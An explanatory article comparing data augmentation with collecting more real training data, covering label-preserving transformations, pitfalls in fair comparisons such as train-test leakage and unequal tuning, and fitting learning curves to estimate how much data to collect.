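# Data Augmentation Versus Collecting More Real Data for Deep Learning

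## Real, augmented and generated examples

Data augmentation techniques enlarge a machine-learning model's training set with altered copies of examples already in it. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a team with one labelled photograph can make a second. Collecting new examples usually takes much more time or money. Clark, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Training Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Radio Frequency Systems*, worked with radio recordings that took four months to collect. Computing ten altered copies of each recording took two to four days. How far a team should rely on such copies depends on how well they substitute for new data.

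### How a network learns, and how it overfits

A deep network is a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Training sets these parameters using examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph or a recording, with a label that gives the correct answer, such as "dog". The training program runs a small batch of inputs through the network and calculates the loss, a single number that measures the mismatch between the outputs and the labels. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. A full pass through the training set is called an epoch. Networks commonly train for dozens of epochs, so training uses each example many times.

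A low loss on the training examples shows little about how well a model will handle new inputs. Developers therefore keep back a test set, labelled examples that play no part in training, and measure the error there. A model that does well on its training set and badly on the test set has overfitted. Networks are prone to overfitting because they are so flexible. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) points out that image models often have orders of magnitude more parameters than training examples. Suppose a training set has twenty dogs, all on grass, and twenty cats, all on sofas. The rule "green means dog" fits all forty photographs but fails on a photograph of a dog indoors. In a set of four thousand photographs, some of the dogs will be on sofas, so the rule no longer fits. Many accidental rules like this one fit a small training set.

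In *Using Voice Transformations to Create Additional Training Talkers for Word Spotting* (1994), Chang and Lippmann trained a network on 24 male talkers to pick out twenty keywords in recorded conversations, then tested it on 11 others. Over ten epochs, the score on the training talkers kept rising, while the score on the new talkers soon levelled off. When they altered the voices in the training recordings a little differently at every epoch, the training score was lower because the altered voices were harder to fit, but the test score kept rising and ended at 71.2%, compared with 68.3% without the alterations. A separate network for female talkers gained 2.5 percentage points.

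### Three sources of training data

A real example is an observation that someone has collected from the world and labelled. Radio engineers tend to say "captured" instead of "collected". An augmented example is a transformed copy of a real example, with the same label. A generated example comes from a simulator or a generative model (a model that produces new images, sound or text) and is not a transformation of any one real example.

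| | Real | Augmented | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | A photograph of a dog | The same photograph, mirrored | A picture of a dog from an image generator |
| Sound | A recording of a phone call | The same call with its frequencies stretched by 5% | A sentence from a speech synthesiser |
| Radio | A transmission that a receiver picked up outdoors | The same recording with extra noise | A signal that software computed from the transmitter's equations |

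Papers use the word "augmentation" inconsistently. Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, count the generation of new data points as augmentation. Wong, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *The RFML Ecosystem*, a survey of machine learning on radio signals, apply the word to datasets that mix captured and simulated signals. Augmented and generated examples can be separated more clearly by their origin. An augmented example is made from one identifiable real example and takes its label from it, while a generated example gets its label from whoever set up the simulator or wrote the prompt.

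Whether an example comes from a real one also matters in practice. A simulator contains only what its builders included, and Liu and David list typical omissions such as friction, changes in light and sensor delays. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between simulation and reality the reality gap. An augmented copy starts from a real recording, so it keeps most of the real-world detail, including effects that nobody knows how to model. However, augmentation requires a base set, the collection of real examples from which the copies are made.

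### Transformations that keep the label

Geiping and colleagues write an augmented example as (T(x), y), where x is the real input, y is its label and T is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen set. Only x changes, so the transformation must be label-preserving, meaning that y is still correct for T(x). Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the task. A mirrored dog is still a dog, but a mirrored 2 is not a digit, and a 6 turned upside down is a 9 with the wrong label. Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) give the same warning in *ActiveAugment* about flipping medical images where left and right matter.

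A good transformation alters nuisance variables, which change the input but not the correct answer, such as lighting, background noise or the tilt of a camera. Which variables are nuisances depends on the task. For example, every radio transmitter distorts its signal slightly because of tiny manufacturing flaws. Wong and colleagues explain that these distortions are a nuisance for a network that identifies the modulation (the scheme by which a signal carries information), but a network that identifies the individual transmitter needs to detect them. A transformation that scrambles the distortions would help the first network but make the second one's labels wrong.

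Augmenting the data can be easier than building indifference to tilt or noise directly into the model. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) explains that writing a program to slant a handwritten digit is easy, but writing one that recognises a digit at any slant can be arbitrarily hard. Training on slanted copies leaves the hard part to the learning algorithm and doesn't slow down the finished network.

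The strength of an augmentation needs as much care as its type. Chang and Lippmann listened to speech after stretching or squeezing its frequencies by ratios from 0.6 to 1.8, and judged it reasonably natural only between 0.9 and 1.1. One fixed set of ratios did not suit every talker, because raising the resonant frequencies of an already high voice made it sound unnatural. So they first calculated the ratio that would bring each talker to the group average, then added a small random amount.

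### Stored copies and fresh copies

In offline, or static, augmentation, a team makes altered copies of its real examples once, before training, and stores them with the originals. The number of copies per real example is the augmentation factor. In *Optimizing the nnU-Net model for brain tumor (Glioma) segmentation* (2025), five altered copies of each of 60 brain scans brought the dataset to 360 scans. In online, or on-the-fly, augmentation, the program randomly alters each real example every time it comes up in training and discards the result after use.

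Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs and there is enough computing time to run 110,000 pictures through the network. Storing ten altered copies of each photograph gives 11,000 pictures, including the originals, and the network trains on each one ten times. If fresh copies are made during training instead, the network sees each photograph 110 times, altered differently each time. It may then train on 110,000 different pictures, which makes overfitting harder.

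Disk space also limits how many copies can be stored. Clark and colleagues could store only ten per recording, and *Tokenizing Semantic Segmentation with Run Length Encoding* (2026), a study of networks that outline objects in images, had room for fewer than ten per photograph on a large dataset. In that study, 100,000 training steps with fresh copies, made during training, matched 400,000 with stored ones. But fresh copies were slow to prepare, and the stored version could run a million steps in the same time as those 100,000, so stored copies came out slightly ahead. The delay mostly disappears when copies are quick to prepare, as with flips and crops. *A Data-Centric Approach to 3D Semantic Segmentation of Railway Scenes* (2025) directly compared the two methods for labelling 3D scans, with extra human figures as the augmentation, and the best model overall came from pasting the figures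 in afresh during training.

### From warped digits to automatic policies

Most of these ideas were in place by the mid-1990s. In 1996 Yaeger, Lyon and Webb's *Effective Training of a Neural Network Character Classifier for Word Recognition* described the handwriting recogniser in Apple's Newton handheld computer, which was trained on pen strokes randomly skewed, rotated and rescaled at each presentation. The paper contrasted this with the "static replication" of Chang and Lippmann, a little unfairly, since they had tried fixed ratios only in preliminary experiments before moving to random ones. Simard and colleagues added elastic distortions, which shift every pixel by a smoothed random amount to imitate the wobble of hand muscles. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, their simple two-layer network made 1.6% errors without distortions, 1.1% with slants,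 shifts and similar changes, and 0.7% with elastic distortions. A convolutional network, a design suited to images, reached 0.4%.

AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition, added changes of brightness and colour to the geometric ones. At the time, people chose transformations largely by rule of thumb, and later methods automated the choice. AutoAugment (2019) ran a compute-intensive trial-and-error search for the best combination on each dataset. RandAugment (2020) reduced the search to two settings, the number of transformations applied in a row and their strength. TrivialAugment (2021) dropped the search and applies one random transformation at a random strength to each image, with excellent results on several benchmarks. *Ctrl-A* (2026) distinguishes policies that a search fixes before training from policies that adapt during training.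 ActiveAugment (Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi, August 2026) is adaptive. For every image, it tries each available transformation and trains on the copy that the current model handles worst. In tests on eight datasets it beat AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment, with the largest gains where labels were scarcest. A person still has to list the transformations that keep the label, and the method does not check that list.

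### A thousand dogs, or a hundred dogs ten times over

A network that recognises dogs could be trained on a thousand photographs of a thousand dogs, or on ten altered copies of each of a hundred photographs of different dogs. Both sets contain a thousand pictures, but the second shows only a hundred dogs, with variations in lighting, framing and tilt. If none of them is a greyhound, brightening or rotating the photographs will not produce one. Nor will it show the far side of a dog photographed from the left.

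Good evidence suggests that this kind of variety matters more than the number of pictures, even when every picture is real. *Tree Species Identification from Bark Images Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) tested two ways of shrinking a training set. Removing 90% of the photographs at random lowered accuracy by about 5%, while removing 90% of the trees lowered it by more than 30%. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) found a similar pattern with places in wildlife images. A network trained on images from ten locations reached 80.6% accuracy at new locations with a quarter of the images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. If new photographs of the same tree or place add so little, altered copies of one photograph are unlikely to make up for missing trees.

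The dog picture makes augmentation look weaker than it sometimes is, because some transformations add more variation than others. A longer or shorter vocal tract shifts the resonances of a voice roughly in proportion, so when Chang and Lippmann stretched the frequencies of a recording, they were in effect creating a new talker. There is no similar way to turn a picture of a beagle into one of a greyhound. Chang and Lippmann's gain of 2.5 to 2.9 points was about what they would have expected from twice as much real data, which typically added 2 to 4 points for a strong word spotter on the same database. The match is rough, because the 2 to 4 point figure comes from another researcher's experience and not from a side-by-side test.

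The value of augmented data can be measured in two ways, which people often confuse. One compares a single augmented example with a single real one. The other compares training on the whole augmented dataset with training on the original data alone. The two can give very different answers. Suppose a network trained on a thousand augmented copies of a hundred dog photographs classifies 78% of test pictures correctly, and that matching this without augmentation would take 200 real photographs. Each copy is then worth only a fifth of a real photograph, but augmentation has doubled the value of the original hundred.

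Real experiments show the same split. Clark and colleagues found that, among networks trained on the same total number of examples, those trained only on captured recordings did best. Among networks trained with the same number of captured recordings, the augmented ones generally did better, provided that the alterations followed the noise and tuning errors measured in the field. When Geiping and colleagues replaced every image in a set of small colour photographs with one TrivialAugment copy, accuracy fell. When the same policy made fresh copies throughout training, 50,000 images were about as useful as 150,000 without augmentation.

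A team deciding whether to pay for more real data needs to know the value of augmenting the whole base set, because augmented copies cost almost nothing to make. The value of a single copy is mainly useful as a caution that augmenting a dataset to ten times its size is not equivalent to collecting ten times as much real data. Both values change with the size of the base set, since each additional real example usually improves a model less than the one before.

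## Setting up a fair comparison

To find out how many more real photographs would help a model as much as an augmentation does, a team trains one model with augmentation on the photographs it has. It then trains other models without augmentation on larger and larger real sets until one scores as well. The comparison is fair only if the models differ in nothing but their training data. In practice they differ in other ways too, and most of these differences make augmentation look better than it is.

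### A test set of real examples

The test set should consist of real examples from the conditions in which people will use the model. If it comes from the same collection as the training data, a model can score well for the wrong reasons. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) audited a popular public collection of brain scans that show one of three kinds of tumour or none. A simple classifier given only each image's dimensions and colour format told tumour from no tumour with 91.8% accuracy, where always answering "tumour" would give 75%. Most of the tumour scans shared one image size and almost none of the tumour-free scans had it, a pattern that a hospital's own scans would not have.

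The test set also contained 76 images of glioma, one of the tumour types, from a source that had supplied none of the training gliomas. The models recognised these poorly, but that source's labels are in doubt, and mislabelling may explain part of the failure.

Including altered copies in the test set is more debatable. *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?* (Ameen, Badary and colleagues, 2023) recommends it after an experiment with microscope images of bladder tissue. Models trained without augmentation scored lower on a test set with rotated and mirrored copies than on the original images, and the paper treats the lower score as more realistic. That is reasonable for tissue on a slide, which has no right way up. For most other tasks, testing on altered copies biases the comparison toward augmentation, because a model trained on rotated copies is then tested on rotated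 copies, whether or not rotated inputs occur in use. The paper also counts narrower error bars as a benefit, but they overstate the precision because eight versions of one image are not eight independent tests.

### Splitting by source before augmenting

Teams usually divide their data into a training set, a test set and a validation set, which contains labelled examples for comparing settings and deciding when to stop training. Leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training, and augmentation makes this very easy. Suppose a team makes ten augmented copies of every image, shuffles them with the originals and sets aside a fifth for testing. The chance that none of the ten other versions of a given test image are in the training set is about one in ten million.

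Ameen and colleagues measured the effect by comparing eleven ways of ordering the steps. When they augmented the images before splitting them, accuracy reached 99.38%. When they set the test images aside first, the best accuracy on augmented test images was 97.15%, with more than four times as many errors. In a comparison with an unaugmented model, only the augmented model's accuracy would be inflated this way, and all of the inflation would count as a gain from augmentation. Even 97.15% may be too high, because they describe splitting the photographs rather than the 90 slides the photographs came from.

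Related images can leak without any augmentation at all. A brain scan is a stack of two-dimensional slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021), Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues trained three networks to tell patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. They divided the data once by slice, so that the same person could appear in both training and test sets, and once by person. One of the three networks, ResNet-18, gave these accuracies on the test slices:

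| Task | Divided by slice | Divided by person |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, 200 people | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Alzheimer's, 34 people | 99.0% | 57.5% |
| Parkinson's, 34 people | 92.6% | 51.4% |
| Random labels, 200 people | 93.7% | 50.8% |

The last row explains the others. Yagis and colleagues labeled each person at random, so there was no disease to detect and a valid score would be about 50%. The network reached 93.7% by matching test slices to people in the training set and repeating their labels. The networks also overfitted heavily when the data was split by person, and the researchers acknowledge that better training might have narrowed the gap.

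For a team choosing between more data and augmentation, the worst effect of such a leak is that it distorts the apparent value of more patients. With the leaky split by slice, another of the three networks scored 99.2% with 34 people and 94.2% with 200, which makes recruiting 166 more people look harmful. With the split by person, its score rose from 54.4% with 34 people to 66.0% with 200, a gain of almost 12 points.

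The remedy is to decide what will be new when the model is in use, such as the patient, the device or the recording session, and to put all the data from each one on the same side of the split. Augmentation should come after the split. The size of the error is hard to predict. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* compared splitting by person with splitting by piece, using recordings of brain activity cut into five-second pieces. Splitting by person lowered accuracy by 28 points on one dataset, 13 on another and 4 on a third.

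Public datasets with a predefined split need the same check. Duong and colleagues audited a brain-tumour collection whose curator had announced that the second version, released in February 2026, was free of overlap. Their first search for duplicates linked 757 of the 1,600 test images to the training set, and the number rose to 1,269 (79%) when they also compared mirrored and rotated versions. Only 87 test images had neither a copy nor another image of the same patient in training. When the team grouped images by patient and by the newly found copies, the models scored 3 to 8 points lower than on the team's earlier split, which had already kept the known duplicates together.

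### Equal tuning

Before training, researchers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step shifts the parameters, and the weight decay, which limits overfitting by pulling the parameters towards small values. They tend to spend more effort on the settings for their new method than on those for the plain model they compare it with.

*Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022) tested ten methods designed for small datasets, published between 2017 and 2021, on five image collections: everyday objects, birds, skin lesions, satellite images and medieval handwriting. Four of the five had 500 to 600 images for training and validation. On each collection, every method, including an ordinary network with the standard loss, got the same search budget of 100 or 250 trial settings, scored on validation images.

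With the default settings people use for large datasets, the ordinary network averaged 57.7%, and all ten specialised methods beat it. With tuned settings it averaged 70.2%, and only one of the ten, Harmonic Networks at 74.0%, was clearly better. On the handwriting data, tuning alone raised the ordinary network from 48% to 70%. Much of the apparent progress over several years came from comparing new methods with a badly trained network. None of the ten methods was a new kind of augmentation, and all the models trained with standard flips, shifts or crops, so the result applies to augmentation only by analogy.

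Hernández-García and König (2019) give a more direct reason to expect the same bias in *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks*. They found that networks trained with augmentation alone adapted easily to different amounts of data, while networks that relied on weight decay and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) needed new settings each time. Reusing one set of settings for every dataset size therefore hurts the unaugmented models more than the augmented ones. Geiping and colleagues reused one learning rate and one weight decay throughout, so their finding that augmentation made 50,000 images as useful as 150,000 may somewhat overstate the benefit. A careful team would search for the best settings for each model at each dataset size, always using the validation set, since choosing settings by their test scores is another form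 of leakage.

### Equal training steps

Training every model for the same number of epochs makes the comparison unfair because larger datasets get more training steps. With 160 epochs and batches of 128, a set of 10,000 images gets 12,500 steps and a set of 100,000 gets 125,000, so part of the larger set's advantage comes from the extra training. The same problem arises when a team stores augmented copies. If it adds ten copies of each image and keeps the number of epochs, the augmented model trains for eleven times as many steps, and some of its gain might have come from longer training on the originals.

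Geiping and colleagues trained every model for 60,000 steps, whatever the size of its dataset, so that a larger dataset would add distinct data without adding training steps. *Amortized Nonlinear Variable Selection with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) uses the same rule for the same reason.

Under this rule, each example in a smaller set is repeated more often, as *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) points out. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments, 60,000 steps meant 160 passes through 48,000 images but 7,680 passes through 1,000. A schedule that suits one size may be too long or too short for another, so it is worth rerunning a few models with a different schedule. Geiping and colleagues ran several augmented models four times as long and found only small changes. With random crops, for example, 48,000 images matched 2.74 times as many unaugmented images, compared with 2.59 times in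 the shorter runs.

Augmentation can still help when models train for the same number of steps. In *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021) put several differently altered copies of each image into a batch instead of one. This improved test accuracy even with the same number of steps and the same total computation.

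### Repeated runs on fresh subsets

Two runs of the same training recipe get different scores because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. With small datasets, the score also depends on which examples were sampled. A small error in measured accuracy becomes a large one when a team converts it into an amount of data. If doubling the real data adds two percentage points of accuracy, a one-point gain from chance looks like the effect of about 40% more data.

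Published comparisons often ignore this. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined a representative group of medical imaging papers. More than 80% of them claimed that a new method beat existing ones. In 86% of the classification papers, the probability that the claim was false exceeded 5%.

Geiping and colleagues ran each of their main experiments at least five times, with a new random subset each time. Brigato and colleagues averaged 30 runs, ten on each of three training subsets for most of the datasets. When a smaller set represents the data of a team that visited fewer patients or places, the subsets should leave out whole sources, because losing trees hurt performance far more than losing pictures in the bark photograph experiments. Duong and colleagues removed whole patients and whole groups of copies when they cut their training data to as little as 1%.

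The spread between runs also helps in judging each transformation. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) compared the average score with each transformation to the unaugmented model's score, plus or minus its standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average over several runs. It classed transformations that scored above this range as effective, those within it as ineffective, and those below it as harmful. Models using only the most effective transformations did best, and adding the rest gradually lowered performance.

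### Harm that an average hides

Even a clean, well-tuned and repeated comparison can mislead if it reports only the average accuracy across classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with random cropping, which cuts out a random piece of each photograph and enlarges it. They varied the smallest piece allowed from the whole picture down to 8% of its area and averaged the results of 20 networks per setting. As the smallest piece shrank, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

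A year earlier, *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) reported that random cropping hurt about 12% of ImageNet classes. "Cassette player" lost an average of 22 points and was worse in all 25 paired comparisons. The paper found no pattern in the labels of the harmed classes.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that much of the harm from augmentation came from ImageNet's labels, which give each photograph one class even though many photographs show several objects or fit several classes. When they rescored the networks with labels that accept every correct answer, the average drop on the 50 worst-hit classes shrank from 5 points to 1. The drop disappeared for "barn spider", which scored best with the most severe cropping.

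The remaining harm comes from crops that make one class look like another. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but still be labeled "car", so the network learns to answer "car" for photographs of wheels. Similarly, a crop from a picture of an academic gown may contain only the mortarboard. Balestriero and colleagues had tried switching off random cropping for the harmed classes, which made the harm worse. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this changed the wrong classes, because helping "wheel" requires cropping "car" more gently. Kirichenko's team tested this on the 50 classes with the largest increase in false positives.

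| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Severe for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Milder for the 50 classes that attracted wrong answers | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The targeted policy recovered a little under half of what mild cropping would have restored, at a cost of 0.1 points on average.

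Balestriero and colleagues found that weight decay can also make accuracy uneven across classes, and Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, argue that this unevenness is a general consequence of training for the best average performance. Their method gives more weight during training to the classes with the lowest accuracy. On six datasets, it made accuracy more even across classes with little drop in average accuracy.

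Teams short of data should pay close attention to their rarest classes. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) trained classifiers of animal breeds on a dataset with few photographs of some breeds. Traditional augmentation widened the accuracy gap between common and rare breeds by 15.7%, from 12.8 points to nearly 15, and the gap grew in all three repeated runs. Three runs are few, but the result suggests that augmentation can match 2,000 extra photographs in average accuracy and still fail the class for which a team most needs them. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing, class by class, which examples each model misses and what wrong answers it gives.

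### A checklist for other people's claims

- Does the test set hold only unaltered real examples, from conditions like those in which the model will work?
- Did the researchers divide the data by patient, device or session before they made any copies? Be suspicious if a paper counts images but never people, or reports 99% accuracy from a few dozen patients.
- Did the unaugmented model get its own search for settings, at every dataset size? Default settings are a bad sign.
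- Did all the models train for the same number of steps, and not just the same number of epochs?
- How many runs stand behind each number, did each use a new subset, and is the gain larger than the spread between runs?
- Are there results for each class, especially the rare ones and those where a mistake is costly?

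## Measuring how performance grows with real data

A fair comparison shows whether an augmentation helped. To express the benefit as an equivalent number of real examples, a team also needs to know how much extra real examples would have helped. A learning curve shows this by plotting test error against the number of training examples. The curve is steep at first and then flattens.

### Why the curve flattens

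*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the shape of the learning curve from how often different situations come up. In the simplest version of the model, a learner handles a situation correctly once it has seen it, so its error is the chance that the next situation is new. If there are 100 equally common situations, the error is 37% after 100 examples, 2% after 400 and practically zero after 1,600.

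Real data usually has a few common situations and many rare ones. Suppose the second most common situation appears a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. The error is then about 7% after 100 examples, 3.5% after 400 and 1.7% after 1,600. Each fourfold increase in examples only halves the error, because most new examples show situations the learner already handles. This slower decline is a power law.

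Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation. A network can often handle a situation it has never seen because the situation resembles ones it has seen. Novikov also shows that quite different mechanisms produce the same curve, so a power law in a team's own measurements is weak evidence about its cause.

### Three regions and a formula

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors. They trained on random subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best model size at each step. They describe three regions:

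- With very little data, models do little better than guessing. On ImageNet, this lasted until the networks had about 25 photographs per class.
- In the power-law region, every doubling of the data removes the same proportion of the error.
- Eventually the error reaches a floor, set by ambiguous inputs, wrong labels and similar problems. Hestness and colleagues saw a floor only on toy problems, never on their real tasks.

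One formula covers the last two regions:

error = a·n^(-c) + b

Here n is the number of training examples, b is the error floor, a sets the height of the curve and c sets how fast the error falls towards the floor. To halve the error above the floor, a team has to multiply its data by k = 2^(1/c).

| Exponent c | Share of the error above the floor that doubling the data removes | Data needed to halve the error above the floor |
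|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times as much |
| 0.35 | 22% | about 7 times |
| 0.13 | 9% | about 207 times |
| 0.07 | 5% | about 20,000 times |

Theory often predicts an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Hestness and colleagues, taking the floor as zero, mostly found values between 0.07 and 0.35: about 0.31 for the error rate on ImageNet, 0.30 for speech, 0.13 for translation and 0.07 for predicting the next word. An exponent of 0.07 implies that halving the loss takes about 20,000 times as much data. Loss is not an error rate, so this does not mean that a language model needs 20,000 times the text to make half as many mistakes.

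Changing a network's design moved the curve up or down but left the exponent almost the same. For example, two very different speech recognisers both had an exponent of 0.30. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent, and listed augmentation among the things still to test.

A plateau can also come from a network that is too small. In the speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. A team whose curve has flattened should try a larger network before concluding that more data won't help.

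Other curves sometimes fit better than the power law. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, point out that Hestness and colleagues never compared it with other curves or measured how well it fitted. They conclude that it is a good candidate but that no single formula suits every problem. In one comparison they cite, of decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential curve fitted best on 64 and a power law with a floor on only 13. The evidence for power laws is stronger for deep networks.

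### Fitting a curve to the data in hand

A team can measure its own curve by pretending to have less data than it has:

1. Set the test data aside, then draw subsets of the training data that roughly double in size, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 photographs.
2. At each size, train several models on different subsets, choosing the settings afresh each time, and average their test errors.
3. Fit the formula to the averages, along with at least one other type of curve. Leave out the largest size at first, to check how well each curve predicts it.
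4. Refit with every size included and find where the curve reaches the target.
5. Collect part of the missing data, train on everything, add the new result to the curve and fit again.

In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested short-range extrapolation on 16 versions of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. From the errors with 25, 50, 100 and 200 photographs per class, they predicted the error with 400 to within about 0.9 percentage points on average. Their fit gave less weight to results from small subsets, which vary more from run to run.

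The floor was much harder to pin down. Hoiem and colleagues repeatedly simulated four noisy measurements and fitted a new curve each time. The fitted error at the sizes they had measured stayed stable, while the predicted floor varied widely. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a team has trained on up to 2,000 photographs and wants an error of 6%. Two curves fit its measurements about equally well:

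| Curve | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Photographs needed for 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 5%, c = 0.5 | 35.0% | 26.2% | 20.0% | 15.6% | 225,000 |
| No floor, c = 0.39 | 35.0% | 26.7% | 20.4% | 15.6% | 23,000 |

The two curves differ by at most about half a point in the measured range, less than the usual spread between runs, but one gives a data requirement almost ten times as large as the other's. Two fitted curves also gave very different data requirements in a study of radio signals.

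Hoiem and colleagues therefore prefer to report two steadier numbers, the error at the full dataset size and a measure of slope that they call data-reliance. Multiplying the amount of data by d changes the error by roughly (1/√d − 1) times the data-reliance. If a model has an error of 30% and a data-reliance of 10 points, four times the data would lower the error to about 25%, and a quarter of the data would raise it to about 40%. This approximation gets worse further from the measured size.

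### How far one estimate can miss

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) tested whether a team can use fitted curves to estimate how much data to collect. They used seven combinations of dataset and task: three image classification problems, finding objects in photographs, finding objects in 3D around a car, labelling every pixel of a street scene, and drawing an overhead map from a car's cameras. For each, they compared four types of curve that keep rising but gradually flatten: a power law with a floor, a logarithm, an arctangent and an algebraic root.

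Reaching 67% accuracy on ImageNet took about 900,000 photographs. Curves fitted to subsets of up to 600,000 predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 points, but their estimates of the number of photographs needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. When a curve is nearly flat, a small error in accuracy corresponds to a large error in the number of photographs.

Lucas and colleagues then simulated data collection. They started each task with 10% of the dataset (20% for object detection in photographs), fitted a curve, added the amount of data the curve predicted they would need, and checked the score. If the score fell short, they refitted the curve and added more data, for up to one, three or five rounds. They read each score off a curve drawn through the scores of models they had already trained, rather than training a new model every time.

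With a single round of collection, the power law, logarithm and root curves underestimated the data needed on every task except object detection in photographs. The arctangent tended to overestimate it, giving up to five times the amount needed on three datasets and more than ten times on the overhead maps. Yet the arctangent had predicted accuracy best on all three classification datasets. Starting from 10% of ImageNet, it had an average error of 3 points, compared with 24 for the power law, but its first-round estimate would still have been about 4.5 million photographs. How well a curve predicts accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it will give a sensible estimate of how much data to collect.

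To counter the underestimates, Lucas and colleagues added a correction factor, aiming a few points above the real target. They set its size by simulating data collection on CIFAR-10, a simpler relative of CIFAR-100, and raising the factor until every target was met. They then used the same factor for the other datasets. The table gives the results for the power law. Each number is the lowest ratio, across all targets, of the data collected to the minimum needed to meet the target. A number below 1 means they collected too little data for at least one target.

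| Task | 1 round | 5 rounds | 1 round, corrected | 5 rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-100 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Classifying ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| Finding objects in photographs | 1.08 | 1.10 | 6.42 | 2.03 |
| Labelling street scenes | 0.49 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| Drawing overhead maps | 0.58 | 0.94 | 24.58 | 1.07 |

Several rounds of collection brought the power law close to the target, and the correction brought it past the target. Used in a single round, the correction was risky because it could lead a team to collect many times the necessary data. With both, the three optimistic curves led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum across all the targets and datasets. Each round adds a measurement closer to the target, so the next prediction doesn't have to extrapolate as far. A team can also fix an underestimate with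 another round, but it can't return photographs it has already paid to collect and label. Lucas and colleagues therefore recommend an optimistic curve, a correction factor and up to five rounds. The right number of rounds for a team depends on the cost of starting each one.

If only one round of data collection is left, they suggest fitting many curves and treating the smallest and largest estimates as a range. The range contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time for image classification and 83 to 91% of the time for 3D objects around a car. In the 3D case, however, it ran from roughly half the true requirement to about 30 or 40 times that amount, which is too wide to plan with.

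Some of the larger errors may reflect how the models were trained. In this study, power-law predictions starting from 10% of CIFAR-10 were off by 39 points on average. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, used a similar design with their own training recipe and subsets, and their power-law predictions were off by 0.9 points. They warn that the two figures may not be comparable, but the gap is still a good reason to tune the small models carefully before concluding that the power law is at fault.

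### Starting from a few examples per class

Extrapolation is least reliable when it is based on training sets so small that the model does little better than guessing, or on slightly larger ones. Error falls slowly at these sizes, so a power law fitted to these measurements predicts that it will always fall slowly and greatly overestimates the data needed. Jain and colleagues studied this problem with networks pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tuned on a few examples per class. On three of 16 image classification datasets, the power law overestimated the data needed by a factor of more than a thousand.

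Their alternative is the piecewise power law. When error and dataset size are both on logarithmic scales, a plain power law without a floor is a straight line, while the piecewise version is curved until a switching point and straight after it, with the two parts joining smoothly. The switching point is hard to estimate from five small measurements, so a separate model trained on the curves of other datasets predicts it. When Jain and colleagues extrapolated from up to five examples per class (up to 25 or 30 on three datasets), the piecewise version reduced the average error in predicted accuracy from 9.2 points to 5.8. For ten object detection datasets, it reduced the error from 3.6 to 2.4.

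The new curve alone could still greatly overestimate how much data was needed. On a set of cassava leaf photographs, its estimate was about 90 times the number needed. Extra rounds don't help when the first one overshoots, so Jain and colleagues also limited the size of each round. A team collects only as much data as keeps the curve's margin of uncertainty within 5 points, then refits the curve. On the cassava photographs, this reduced the total to about 1.5 times the number needed, in an average of 3.7 rounds. On photographs of cars, the total fell from about 16 times the number needed to 1.2 times. The worst remaining result among the classification datasets was 2.3 times, on a collection of textures.

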